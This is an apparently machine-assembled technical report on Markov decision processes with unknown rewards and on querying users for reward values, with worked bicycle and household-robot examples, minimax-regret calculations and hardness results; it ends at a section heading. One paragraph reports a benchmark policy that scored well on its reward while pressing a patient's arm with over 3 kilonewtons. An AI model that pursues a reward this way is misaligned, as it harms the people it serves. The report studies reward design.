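# Markov decision processes with unknown rewards, and asking a user for the missing values

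## What an MDP with unknown rewards is, and why a user must be asked

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a series of choices whose consequences depend partly on chance. Planners use MDPs to schedule maintenance, manage stock, compare medical treatments and steer robots. The model normally includes a known number, called the reward, for how good each action is in each situation. Often nobody knows these numbers, because they express the preferences of a particular person who has never quantified them. An imprecise-reward MDP (IRMDP) replaces the single reward function with a set of reward functions that might be the true one. Research on IRMDPs addresses the connected problems of how to choose well while some rewards are still unknown and which questions to ask the person who could supply them.

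### The standard model

A commuter decides at the start of each month whether to ride her bicycle or hand it in for repair. The bicycle's condition, sound or worn, is the *state*, and riding and repairing are the *actions*. The *transition probability* P(t|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state t a month later. In this example, a sound bicycle that she rides for a month stays sound with probability 0.75 and becomes worn with probability 0.25. A worn bicycle stays worn if she rides it, and a repair always gives her back a sound one. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

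The *reward* r(s,a) is the immediate worth of taking action a in state s. Let a month on a sound bicycle be worth 12 to her, a month on a worn one 4, and a month with a repair, when she pays a bill and often takes the bus, −6. A *discount factor* γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward n months away by γⁿ. Here γ = 0.8, which is low for monthly decisions but keeps the arithmetic short. The *initial state distribution* α gives the probability of starting in each state. She starts with a sound bicycle, so α(sound) = 1.

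A *policy* π is a rule giving the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its *value* V(s) is the expected discounted sum of all rewards from state s onward. For a policy with one definite action per state, the value satisfies

V(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σₜ P(t|s,π(s)) V(t),

that is, this month's reward plus the discounted value of wherever the bicycle ends up. For the policy "ride while sound, repair when worn" this gives two equations:

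V(sound) = 12 + 0.8 × [0.75 V(sound) + 0.25 V(worn)]

V(worn) = −6 + 0.8 V(sound)

The solution is V(sound) = 45 and V(worn) = 30. If she never repairs, the corresponding values are 40 and 20.

The *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the worth of taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. With a worn bicycle and the repairing policy, repairing at once has a Q-value of 30, while riding one more month first has 4 + 0.8 × 30 = 28. So delay doesn't pay. A policy is optimal when no such departure pays in any state, and the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, puts this in one line:

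V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₜ P(t|s,a) V*(t) ].

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) prove that this equation has exactly one solution when there are finitely many states and actions, and that some policy with one fixed action per state attains it from every starting state.

### Counting visits instead of adding up values

There is a second way to compute the 45, and it matters more for what follows, because it keeps the rewards apart from everything else. The *occupancy frequency* f(s,a) is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. A visit now counts 1, a visit next month 0.8, a visit the month after 0.64, and so on. The frequencies obey a flow equation, one for each state t:

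Σₐ f(t,a) = α(t) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(t|s,a) f(s,a).

The left side is the total frequency at t. The right side is the chance of starting at t plus the discounted inflow from all states. Any non-negative f that satisfies these equations comes from some policy, and dividing f(s,a) by the total frequency at s gives the probability that this policy takes a in s.

For the repairing policy, write x for the frequency of riding sound and y for that of repairing when worn. Then x = 1 + 0.8(0.75x + y) and y = 0.8 × 0.25x, so x = 25/6 and y = 5/6. They add up to 5, which is 1/(1 − γ), as the frequencies of any policy must. The policy's value is the sum of f times r:

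25/6 × 12 + 5/6 × (−6) = 50 − 5 = 45.

Never repairing gives frequencies of 2.5 for riding sound and 2.5 for riding worn, for a value of 30 + 10 = 40. The rewards are used only in the last step, so someone who knew nothing about the commuter's tastes could work out both sets of frequencies in advance and wait for her to supply the rewards. Value is also linear in the rewards, and Grand-Clément attributes most of the good behaviour of MDPs with uncertain rewards to this linearity. Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle because changing them also changes the frequencies.

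### Replacing the reward by a set

The −6 came from nowhere. The bill for a repair is easy to find out, but how much a month of buses bothers this commuter is something only she can judge. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, handle such cases by taking the usual list of ingredients and replacing the reward function r by a *feasible reward set* R, which holds every reward function consistent with what is known so far. An IRMDP is therefore the tuple

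⟨S, A, P, γ, α, R⟩,

with states S, actions A and the rest as before. They assume that R is bounded and that linear inequalities describe it, in short Cr ≤ d, where r is the list of all rewards and each row of C and d is one inequality.

(The two Toronto computer scientists print the flow equation in matrix form, as γE⊤f + α = 0, with β for α in the 2010 paper. E is the transition matrix minus 1 at each probability of staying put. Taken literally, this has no solution: every row of E sums to zero, so adding the equations up over all states leaves 1 = 0. The discount factor belongs on the transition probabilities alone, as in the flow equation above.)

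The inequalities can come from an expert, from the user's answers, or from the user's behaviour. Let ρ be the unknown reward of a repair month. A bicycle mechanic might be confident that no customer would put ρ below −20 or above 0, which gives two rows, ρ ≤ 0 and −ρ ≤ 20. If the commuter says that, considering a single month alone, she would rather ride a worn bicycle than have the repair, her answer gives ρ ≤ 4, which the mechanic's bound already implies.

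Learning about ρ from her behaviour requires a further assumption, that she knows her own interests and acts on them. If she repairs her bicycle whenever it is worn, then repairing must be worth at least as much to her as never repairing, so 50 + (5/6)ρ ≥ 40, and ρ is at least −12. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from actions in this way, and it relies heavily on the assumption that people act well. Demonstrations also tend to be patchy, because people can attend to only so much at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) makes this point and proposes that a robot follow up with questions of its own. The robot arm later in the report learns in a related way.

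If ρ is between −12 and 0, the repairing policy is optimal whatever the exact figure, so the user doesn't need to be asked anything more. Regan and Boutilier build on the idea that a good decision often requires much less than the full reward function. Before anyone had watched the commuter, though, ρ could have been anything from −20 to 0, and for the lower part of that range she would do better never to repair. No single policy is optimal across the whole range, so choosing one requires a different criterion. Two candidates are maximin, which guards against low value, and minimax regret, which guards against large losses relative to the best policy. The household robot example in the next section shows how they differ.

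### Why rewards differ from transitions

Transition probabilities can be unknown too, but they can usually be estimated from data. A workshop's records would show how often a month's riding wears out a sound bicycle, an estimate that also applies to the next customer, but not how much the customer minded. Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) contrasts dynamics, which stay fairly stable across an application, with reward functions, which vary with each user's preferences and goals. Their *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) adds that the whole assessment may therefore have to be repeated for every new user. When the objective is simple and measurable, such as the number of parcels a van delivers, the reward can be counted without asking the user.

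In *reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, the reward function is also unknown at the start. But after each action the learner receives a number, the reward for what it has just done, and with enough trials it can learn a policy without a description of the reward function. Regan and Boutilier call the observability of reward a "convenient fiction". Whoever wrote the program that issues the numbers needed the reward function to do so.

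An example from Grand-Clément shows how much reward a planner can lose by not seeing the rewards. There is one state with two actions. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the planner doesn't know which is which. A planner who never sees the rewards gets the best guarantee by choosing at random each time, for an expected total of 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5 when γ = 0.8. A planner who sees the first reward knows the better action from the second round on, and expects 0.5 + 4 = 4.5. Asking a user before the first round would raise the total to the full 5.

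These gains depend on R containing only two candidate reward functions. If R also contained every mixture of the two, as the convex sets of an IRMDP do, the worst case would be the even mixture, where both actions give a reward of one half and information doesn't help. The guarantee would stay at 2.5 with or without a question, although the answer would help under every other reward function in the set. Guaranteed value is therefore a poor measure of a question's worth.

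The monitored MDP lies between the two models. Every action has a reward, but the learner sees it only some of the time. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves the room. The task and the rewards the supervisor would give stay the same, but the learner no longer sees those rewards. The learner may also have to take a deliberate step to see a reward. Examples in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an earlier paper on the same model, include using a special "ask" action and consulting a human expert.

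Even so, such a learner finds out only about the step it has just taken, whereas the user of an IRMDP can answer a question about a month that never happened, in a state the bicycle has never been in. As Regan and Boutilier note, this removes the usual dilemma in reinforcement learning of whether to use a turn to explore or to collect reward. Asking questions does, however, use up the user's time and patience.

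### Why users cannot just write the rewards down

Regan and Boutilier give three reasons why asking the user for all the rewards at the outset works badly.

People find it very hard to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences. The commuter can easily say that she prefers a sound bicycle to a worn one, but she has probably never considered whether that difference is larger or smaller than the difference between a worn bicycle and a month of buses. Any figure she gives on the spot may depend a good deal on chance. Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, describes an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers and then bid for wine and chocolate in a mock auction. Those with digits above 50 bid 60 to 120 per cent more than those with digits below. Although bids are not rewards in an MDP, a person asked for either must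 express a preference as a number.

The number of rewards is itself a burden on the user. The bicycle problem has two states and two actions, so it has four rewards. A problem whose states consist of ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 states, and with five actions it has 5,120 rewards, which few people would be willing to specify. The user has fewer numbers to give when the reward is a sum of a few separate parts, each depending on one or two features. The system for prompting people with dementia, described later in the report, relies on this.

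The least obvious of the three difficulties is that a user may confuse immediate reward with long-term value. If a planner asks the commuter whether it is better to repair her worn bicycle or ride it for another month, she may well say repair, because she is thinking of the sound bicycle she would have next month. Her answer is right about value, since the Q-values are 30 for repairing and 28 for riding, but wrong about reward, since the rewards are −6 for repairing and 4 for riding. If the planner recorded her answer as "the reward of repairing is at least 4", it would exclude the true reward function from R, and no later question could restore it.

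Experimental evidence suggests that people do answer this way. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, taught people a delivery game on a grid, with rewards in dollars, then showed them pairs of short clips of a van driving and asked which they preferred. After dropping participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They compared two models of these answers. The first added up the rewards within each clip. The second measured how far each clip departed from the best possible decisions, which takes into account the value of the states where the clip begins and ends. On a measure of prediction error where random guessing scores 0.69, the first model scored 0.62 and the second 0.57. Among pairs whose clips differed in total reward by the same amount, people still tended to prefer the clip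 with the larger gain in state value.

The gap between the models is modest, and the experimenters had taught participants the rewards, so the experiment shows how people compare clips, not what they privately want. Still, the result is enough to show that the commuter's mistake is a normal one. A sequel, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when a learning program mistakes such answers for statements about reward. The program learns the *advantage* of each action, which is how far the action's Q-value falls short of the best available, and treats that as the reward.

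Experts also have trouble designing reward functions. The survey *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected accounts of reward design from the researchers behind eight publications. All eight teams had tuned their reward functions by hand, through trial and error, until the car drove acceptably. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) still describes the work as largely restricted to experts. Language models can now draft and revise the reward code, and their drafts often outperform human ones, but the procedure is still to propose a reward, train a policy, look at the result and try again.

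*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, includes a task in which a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. The policy scored well on the task's reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the benchmark's authors also rated clips of the trained policies. They agreed closely on whether a task was done (a correlation of 0.83) and much less on whether it was done in a natural way (0.54). With only two raters, some of the disagreement may be noise, but it is what one would expect if completing a task is mostly a matter of fact and doing it properly is a matter of personal judgment.

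### The standard gamble

Decision analysts have a device for getting numbers out of people without asking for numbers on a scale of liking. The *standard gamble* fixes a best outcome and a worst outcome and gives them the utilities 1 and 0. It then offers a choice between some outcome x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. At the p where the person is indifferent, the two options must have the same expected utility, so

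u(x) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Health economists use it to value illnesses. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes the conventional form, in which x is life in a given state of health, the best outcome is perfect health and the worst is immediate death.

For the commuter, let the best outcome be a month on a sound bicycle, the middling one a month on a worn bicycle, and the worst a month with a repair. With the rewards above, she is indifferent when 12p − 6(1 − p) = 4, so p = 5/9. The question must cover only one month, and the bicycle must end that month in the same state in every case. Otherwise her answer would again mix reward with value.

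Making up two of the three utilities is harmless because the scale of rewards is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant k and then adding a constant c changes the value of every policy from V to kV + c/(1 − γ), since the frequencies of any policy sum to 1/(1 − γ). This keeps the order of the policies the same. On the new scale, where riding sound is worth 1, riding worn 5/9 and repairing 0, the repairing policy has a value of about 4.17 and never repairing about 3.89. These are the old values, 45 and 40, after adding 30 and dividing by 18.

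Two reference points can therefore be chosen freely. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* uses two different pairs, one to keep the computation stable and one to report the results. In the bicycle example, 12 and 4 could also be chosen freely once it was clear that a sound bicycle is better than a worn one, so only the −6 gave further information about the commuter.

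Adding a constant is safe only if it applies at every step of a process that runs equally long under every policy. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a robot gets a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches a goal, which ends the episode. Adding 2 to every reward gives the robot 1 for each step it stays away from the goal, so the best policy is never to reach it. This problem does not arise in the infinite-horizon MDPs above, where the rewards never stop.

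The standard gamble assumes that people weigh outcomes by their stated probabilities, but they don't do so exactly. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, valued the same three health states by standard gamble and by a method that trades length of life against health, and got different numbers. The differences disappeared after they corrected for people's aversion to losses, their distorted weighting of probabilities and the way they value extra years. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire in patients* reports that an earlier mailed version was unworkable because many patients had difficulty understanding the task.

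### Kinds of question

Much of the difficulty lies in finding the exact point of indifference, which is unnecessary. A *bound query* fixes the probability and asks for a yes or a no. In an IRMDP it takes the form "Is r(s,a) at least b?" For someone who does not think in rewards, the question can be put as a gamble: would you rather have this outcome for certain, or the gamble with probability p? Either answer moves one end of the interval known to contain the reward. For the commuter, the useful probability to ask about is 2/3, because repairing and never repairing are equally good at that value. If she prefers the gamble to a month on the worn bicycle, she should repair when it is worn, and her exact reward can stay unknown. The section on servers in a data centre covers how to find such points in a problem with hundreds of rewards.

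A *comparison query* asks which of two things the user prefers, without using probabilities. The two things may be single outcomes, whole policies, or trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Each answer is again a linear inequality, since a trajectory's value is the sum of each state-action pair's discounted count times its reward. Regan and Boutilier see a trade-off between comparing policies and comparing trajectories. Comparing whole policies lets a user speak directly about long-term value but takes a lot of thought. Trajectories are easier to picture but full of irrelevant detail. A summary such as "two repairs and ten good months, against no repairs and four good months" may be clearer than either.

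Shi and Knox build their method on comparisons of this kind. They construct hypothetical pairs of trajectories, like "would you rather" questions, so that each answer rules out a large part of the remaining set of reward weights. The number of questions then grows only a little faster than the number of weights. This guarantee assumes that every answer is correct, which is a strong assumption given the experiments above.

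The table sets the fully specified model beside the imprecise one.

| | Fully specified MDP | IRMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | S, A, P, γ, α and one reward function r | S, A, P, γ, α and a set R of reward functions, usually Cr ≤ d |
| Meaning of "optimal" | Highest value, the sum of f times r | Depends on a further criterion, such as minimax regret, unless one policy is best for every r in R |
| Output | An optimal policy | A policy, a limit on how much it can lose, and possibly a next question |
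| Role of the user | States every reward before planning starts | Answers questions that narrow R until the policy is good enough |

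## A household robot with one unknown reward, solved by hand

In this constructed example, a household robot starts in the hall, with γ = 0.9, and has three possible actions there. Tidying the hall earns a known reward of 0.5 per step and leaves the robot in the hall. Moving to the garden earns nothing, but the robot then stays there for good and earns r for each step of work, where r is an unknown number between 0 and 2. Moving to the cellar also earns nothing, and the robot then stays there at an unknown reward between −3 and 0.4 per step. Both unknown rewards depend on the user, who may care a lot about her garden or not at all, and who may not want a robot near her wine. The robot gets no reward signal while it works, so it can't learn r by going to the garden and can only get it from the user.

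Tidying forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Going to the garden is worth 0.9 × r/(1 − 0.9) = 9r, which could be anything from 0 to 18. Going to the cellar is likewise worth nine times its reward, but that is at most 3.6, so the robot should always prefer tidying to the cellar. The best choice therefore depends only on r, and the garden is better than tidying when 9r > 5, or r > 5/9.

(In general formulas r stands for the whole reward function. In this house the garden's number is the only part of it that matters, so the same letter serves for both.)

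### Three criteria, three answers

*Maximin* picks the policy with the best worst-case value over R. In terms of occupancy frequencies, it solves

max over f of [ min over r in R of f · r ],

where f · r is short for the sum of f times r. Tidying is worth 5 whatever the user thinks of gardens, and the garden might be worth nothing, so a maximin robot tidies. If r turns out to be 2, it has given up 18 − 5 = 13.

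Maximising *expected value* requires a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rewards. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its expected value is its value at the average reward. If every r between 0 and 2 is equally likely, the average is 1, and the planner only has to solve an ordinary MDP with r = 1. The garden is then worth 9 and tidying is worth 5, so the robot goes to the garden. The most it can lose by doing so is 5, when r is 0.

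*Minimax regret* limits that loss directly. Regan and Boutilier, who trace the criterion to the statistician Leonard Savage (he suggested it without endorsing it), define it in three stages:

Regret(f, r) = [ max over g of g · r ] − f · r

MaxRegret(f) = max over r in R of Regret(f, r)

MinimaxRegret = min over f of MaxRegret(f)

The first line gives the loss from using policy f instead of g, the best policy for the same reward function. The second finds the reward function that makes this loss largest, and the third finds the policy whose largest loss is smallest.

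Neither of the two pure choices is best here. Let the robot toss a biased coin at the start, going to the garden with probability w and otherwise tidying for ever. If r is 0, it loses 5w on average. If r is 2, it loses 13(1 − w). Raising w makes the first loss bigger and the second smaller, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

5w = 13(1 − w), so w = 13/18 ≈ 0.72, with a max regret of 65/18 ≈ 3.61.

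For r between 0 and 2, the policy's regret is largest at one of the two ends. Regret is the best achievable value, which is a maximum of linear functions of r, minus the policy's value, which is linear in r. This difference is convex, so its maximum over the interval is at an end.

| Policy | Value if r = 0 | Value if r = 1 | Value if r = 2 | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy (maximin) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
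| Garden (expected value) | 0 | 9 | 18 | 5 |
| Garden with probability 13/18 (minimax regret) | 1.39 | 7.89 | 14.39 | 3.61 |

The weight 13/18 is the fraction of the interval where the garden is the better choice, which is every r above 5/9. So the robot goes to the garden with the same probability that a uniform prior would give to the garden being right, although the calculation used no prior. The two probabilities match because there are only two serious options and one of them has a known value.

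Xu's doctoral thesis, *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2009), has an even smaller example. One action has a reward between 0 and 3, and the other has a reward between 1 and 2. The maximin choice is the second action, which has a max regret of 2. Choosing between them with a fair coin has a max regret of 1.

### From one coin toss to a policy

A robot that tosses a coin once has to remember how it landed. The policies used so far can't do this, because they depend only on the current state, and the robot is in the same state, the hall, every time it tidies. Xu proves that some memoryless policy still attains the minimax regret. This is because regret depends on a policy only through its occupancy frequencies, and every policy with memory has the same frequencies as some memoryless policy.

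To find it for the robot, count the visits. Tidying for ever means 10 discounted steps of tidying, and the coin leads to this with probability 5/18, which gives a frequency of 25/9. The move to the garden happens at the first step or never, so its frequency is 13/18. Together they make 3.5 discounted steps in the hall, and the move accounts for

(13/18) / (63/18) = 13/63 ≈ 0.21

of them. So the robot should leave the hall with probability 13/63 at each step. The remaining 6.5 of its 10 discounted steps are in the garden, and its value is 25/18 + 6.5r, the same as for the single coin toss.

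The two robots would still look quite different to the user. The robot with the single coin never leaves the hall in 5 houses out of 18, while the other always reaches the garden eventually, after just under four rounds of tidying on average. Their values are equal only because the discount factor makes a late arrival in the garden count for less.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot first asks the user one bound query, "Is r at least 1?", which cuts the interval in half. If she says yes, the garden is worth at least 9 and the robot should choose it. If she says no, tidying has a regret of up to 4 and the garden a regret of up to 5, so the best mixture chooses the garden with probability 4/9, and the minimax regret is 20/9, or about 2.22.

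"Is r at least 5/9?" is a better question because either answer settles the choice. The robot goes to the garden if the answer is yes and tidies if it is no, with no regret left in either case. A yes doesn't distinguish r = 0.6 from r = 1.9, but the garden is the best choice for both. A planner that always asked about the midpoint would also settle the choice, but with r = 0.6 it would need five questions (at 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625).

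The *value of information* of a question is the expected value of acting after the answer minus the expected value of acting without it. Under the uniform prior, the robot without an answer goes to the garden and expects 9. A yes to the 5/9 question therefore changes nothing. A no comes with probability 5/18. In that case the garden would have been worth only 2.5 on average, and the robot tidies for 5. The gain is

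5/18 × (5 − 2.5) = 25/36 ≈ 0.69.

Learning r exactly is worth the same 25/36, since the extra precision never changes what the robot does. The midpoint question is worth only 1/4, because half the time the answer is no and the robot switches from a garden worth 4.5 on average to tidying worth 5, a gain of 0.5.

The question doesn't have to use the exact threshold. Few people could say whether r is at least 5/9, but the user can probably say whether she would rather have the robot spend one step working in the garden or one step tidying. This is a comparison query, and since a step of tidying earns 0.5, her answer shows whether r is at least 0.5. Asking it raises expected value by 11/16, which is 99 per cent of the gain from knowing r exactly. The exact threshold is 5/9 rather than 0.5 because the robot earns nothing during the step it spends moving.

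| Question | Minimax regret after "yes" | Minimax regret after "no" | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is r at least 1? | 0 | 2.22 | 0.25 |
| Is r at least 0.5? | 0.48 | 0 | 0.69 (11/16) |
| Is r at least 5/9? | 0 | 0 | 0.69 (25/36) |
| Any question about the cellar | 3.61 | 3.61 | 0 |

The cellar has the widest interval, 3.4 compared with 2 for the garden. A planner that asked about its most uncertain reward first would start with the cellar, even though no answer could change what the robot should do.

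The value of asking depends on which of the three criteria the robot uses. By expected value, the best question is worth about 1.4 steps of tidying, so if the interruption would annoy the user more than that, the robot should go to the garden without asking. By minimax regret, the same question removes a possible loss of 3.61. By maximin, it is worth nothing, because the robot is guaranteed 5 with or without an answer.

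### Linked rewards

In the house, the garden's reward and the cellar's vary independently, each within its own interval. When rewards vary this way, maximin is easy to compute for any MDP. Occupancy frequencies are never negative, so lowering a reward can't raise the value of any policy. Every policy therefore has its worst case when all rewards are at their lower bounds, and the planner can solve an ordinary MDP with those rewards. As in any MDP with known rewards, some deterministic policy is then best from every starting state.

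Links between rewards break this. Change the example so that the garden's reward r and the cellar's both lie between 0 and 2 and add up to 2: the user badly wants one of the two jobs done, but the robot can't tell which. The garden alone now guarantees nothing, nor does the cellar, and tidying still guarantees 5. But if the robot tosses a fair coin between the garden and the cellar, its expected value is

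½ × 9r + ½ × 9(2 − r) = 9

for every r. A planner who overlooked the link and used the lower bounds would settle for 5.

Grand-Clément treats this as a game in which the planner chooses the frequencies and an opponent then chooses the rewards from R. When R is convex and compact, the order of play makes no difference, because the value is linear in each player's choice. In this example, the opponent's best move is r = 1, which makes both jobs worth 9. If R is a finite list or a polytope (a bounded set defined by linear inequalities), the planner can find its best frequencies by linear programming.

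Linked rewards also mean that the best policy may depend on where the process starts. Grand-Clément shows this with two states and γ = 0, so that only the first step counts. An unknown t between 0 and 1 fixes the rewards in both states. In the first state the sensible action earns 1 − t. In the second, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one 2t − 1. If the process is certain to start in the second state, t might be 0, the risky action would then earn −1, and the maximin choice is to play safe. If it starts in either state with equal probability, a low t is good news in the first state and partly makes up for the risk in the second. Taking the risky action half the time then gives

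½ × [ (1 − t) + ½(2t − 1) ] = ¼

whatever t is, while always playing safe guarantees nothing. So the right action in the second state depends on whether the process might have started somewhere else.

### The case for and against each criterion

Maximin makes sense when the goal is to avoid a low value, and it usually takes little computation. Its weakness with unknown rewards is that the worst case tends to be the user who has least to gain. The maximin robot plans for a user who gets nothing from her garden and ignores the possibility of a user for whom it would be worth 18.

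A simulation in Xu's thesis shows how far this caution can go. A machine wears out through seven conditions over 20 periods, and in each period the operator either replaces it at a known price or keeps it running at an uncertain cost. Xu drew 300 sets of running costs for each of three settings, from neutral to very unfavourable. The maximin policy was overly conservative even when every cost came from the bad half of its range, because the costs were still rarely all at their maximum. A policy that gave 90 per cent of the weight to likely performance and 10 per cent to the worst case was much more robust than one that ignored the uncertainty, and its average performance was only slightly worse.

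Maximising expected value takes likelihood into account and requires no more computation, but the answer depends on the prior. Suppose the designer believes that half of all users don't care about their gardens at all and that the rest have values of r spread evenly between 0 and 2. The average r is then 0.5, the garden is worth 4.5, and the robot should tidy. Nothing in the problem determines which prior is right. A policy that does well on average over many users may also do badly for this one. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, criticise both worst-case and average objectives because either can favour a policy that falls far below the optimum under some model. In the household example, the shortfalls are 13 and 5.

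A *percentile criterion* lies between the two. It maximises the value that a policy reaches with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Under the uniform prior, r is at least 0.1 with that probability, so the garden scores 0.9 and the robot tidies. At 70 per cent the garden scores 5.4, so the robot chooses the garden. It switches to tidying when the chosen probability rises above 13/18, about 72 per cent. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, present the criterion as a trade-off between optimism and pessimism. According to Regan and Boutilier, Delage and Mannor also use sampling to estimate the value of a noisy answer about a reward.

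The robot's choice depends heavily on the chosen percentage, however. *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists two shortcomings of the criterion, both visible in the house example. The criterion ignores average performance, so at 95 per cent the garden's mean of 9 does not affect the choice. It also ignores everything below the chosen percentile. At 70 per cent the robot would still go to the garden if the least enthusiastic 30 per cent of users hated it, with r at −100. Regan and Boutilier also say that the approach is not fully Bayesian and gives no bound on performance.

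Percentile criteria can also be hard to compute. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) found that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently, including the case of normally distributed rewards, while others are highly intractable. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the general problem is NP-hard when transition probabilities are uncertain.

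Minimax regret needs no prior. Whatever the true rewards of a user in R, no policy would be better for her than the chosen one by more than its max regret. Regan and Boutilier stress that max regret is also useful to a planner who can ask questions, because it is an upper limit on how much further information could add to the value of the current policy. The mixing robot can gain at most 3.61 from any number of answers, and it should stop asking once its max regret reaches zero.

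But minimax regret depends heavily on the ends of the intervals. If an overcautious designer had set the upper limit of r at 20 instead of 2, the weight on the garden would rise from 0.72 to 0.97, even though nobody expects a user with r near 20. Options that the policy never takes can also change the result. If the house had an attic worth 12 to a user with r = 0 and steadily less as r rises, down to −100 at r = 2, the minimax regret policy would never go there. But the attic would raise the regret of the garden at r = 0 from 5 to 12 and that of tidying from 0 to 7, and the weight on the garden would drop from 0.72 to 0.33. Anyone who thinks the choice between garden and hall shouldn't depend on an attic the robot will never enter has a reason to reject the criterion.

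Randomising is awkward too. Grand-Clément points out that it leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which would be hard to explain to, say, a doctor. The 3.61 is also an average over coin tosses. If the single coin sends the robot to tidy for ever and r is 2, the user loses the full 13. A designer who rules out randomisation is left with the garden, which has a max regret of 5 and is also the choice that maximises expected value.

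In *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, Xu and Mannor (2009) return to using a prior and propose minimising a weighted sum of the mean and variance of regret as a compromise. In the house, minimising the mean alone favours the garden, and minimising the variance alone would put about 81 per cent of the weight on the garden. A planner can compute such a policy efficiently, unlike a minimax-regret policy.

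### Why minimax regret is hard to compute

The usual way to solve an MDP is dynamic programming, which works backwards, evaluating each branch separately and then combining the results. Try this on the robot with the single coin. On the branch where it tidies, the worst case is r = 2, with a regret of 13. On the branch where it goes to the garden, the worst case is r = 0, with a regret of 5. Weighting the branches by their probabilities gives

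5/18 × 13 + 13/18 × 5 = 65/9 ≈ 7.22,

twice the true figure. The calculation has let the same user both love her garden and care nothing for it. The error also changes the decision. For a general coin the inflated figure is 13(1 − w) + 5w, which is smallest at w = 1, so a planner using it would always choose the garden and accept a max regret of 5. Regan and Boutilier rejected stage-by-stage computation for this reason. It gives the imaginary opponent too much power, because the opponent can pick new rewards at every stage.

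The only difficulty is keeping the rewards consistent. For one fixed reward function, regret adds up step by step, as *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proves for problems that end at a goal. This also holds with discounting. If r is 2, tidying once before leaving for the garden yields 0.5 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.7 instead of 18, a loss of 1.3. The policy that leaves with probability 13/63 tidies an expected 25/9 times, after discounting, so its regret is again 25/9 × 1.3 = 65/18.

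Xu and Mannor showed that computing a minimax regret policy is NP-hard, even when only the rewards are uncertain. A fast method that worked for every such problem would also give fast methods for many other problems that have none known. The proof in Xu's thesis starts from one of these, the *integer feasibility problem*, which is the task of deciding whether, for a given matrix H and list of limits t, there is a list x of zeros and ones with Hx ≤ t.

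Xu turns the puzzle into an MDP. A safe action has a known reward of −1. The alternative leads to n further choices, one for each entry of x. Each choice is between two actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 0 and add up to −1. The better action in a pair is worth 0 only if the two rewards are exactly 0 and −1; if both are −0.5, it is worth −0.5. Each pair therefore acts like a switch, and the remaining inequalities that define R encode the condition Hx ≤ t. The safe action has a max regret of 1 only if every pair can be worth 0 at the same time, which is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. R is convex and allows fractional settings too, but maximizing regret forces the rewards to the extremes.

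This argument shows that it is hard to compute the max regret of a given policy, a slightly different task from finding the best policy. The result is just as discouraging in practice, because a planner that can't compute a policy's max regret can't guarantee the user anything about it.

The proof uses linked rewards, but Song and Marrero prove that finding a violation of a regret limit is NP-hard even when the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs. In their model, transitions as well as rewards are uncertain. Limiting the uncertainty to a short list of candidates doesn't always make the problem easy either. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves hardness for a finite family of MDPs that differ in their transitions. Each MDP represents one clause of a logical formula, the policy's actions assign true or false to the variables,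 and zero regret in every MDP means the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

When only the rewards differ, a short list does make the problem easy. Xu gives one linear program for when R has few corners, and another for when few policies are optimal for at least one reward function in R. Those policies are called nondominated, and they matter again in the case of prompting people with dementia. The server problem needs algorithms that can handle a very large number of corners. The house problem is easy in both ways, because its R is a rectangle with four corners and only two deterministic policies, tidying and the garden, are ever optimal.

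## Allocating servers in a data centre: asking only about rewards that matter

The household robot's feasible reward set was a rectangle with four corners. In 2009 Regan and Boutilier studied a data centre with 900 unknown rewards, each in its own interval, so R had 2⁹⁰⁰ corners. A policy's regret is still largest at one of these corners, but there are too many for any computer to try. Their method searches for the worst corner without listing the others, and the search also indicates which reward to ask about next.

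### A user made of software

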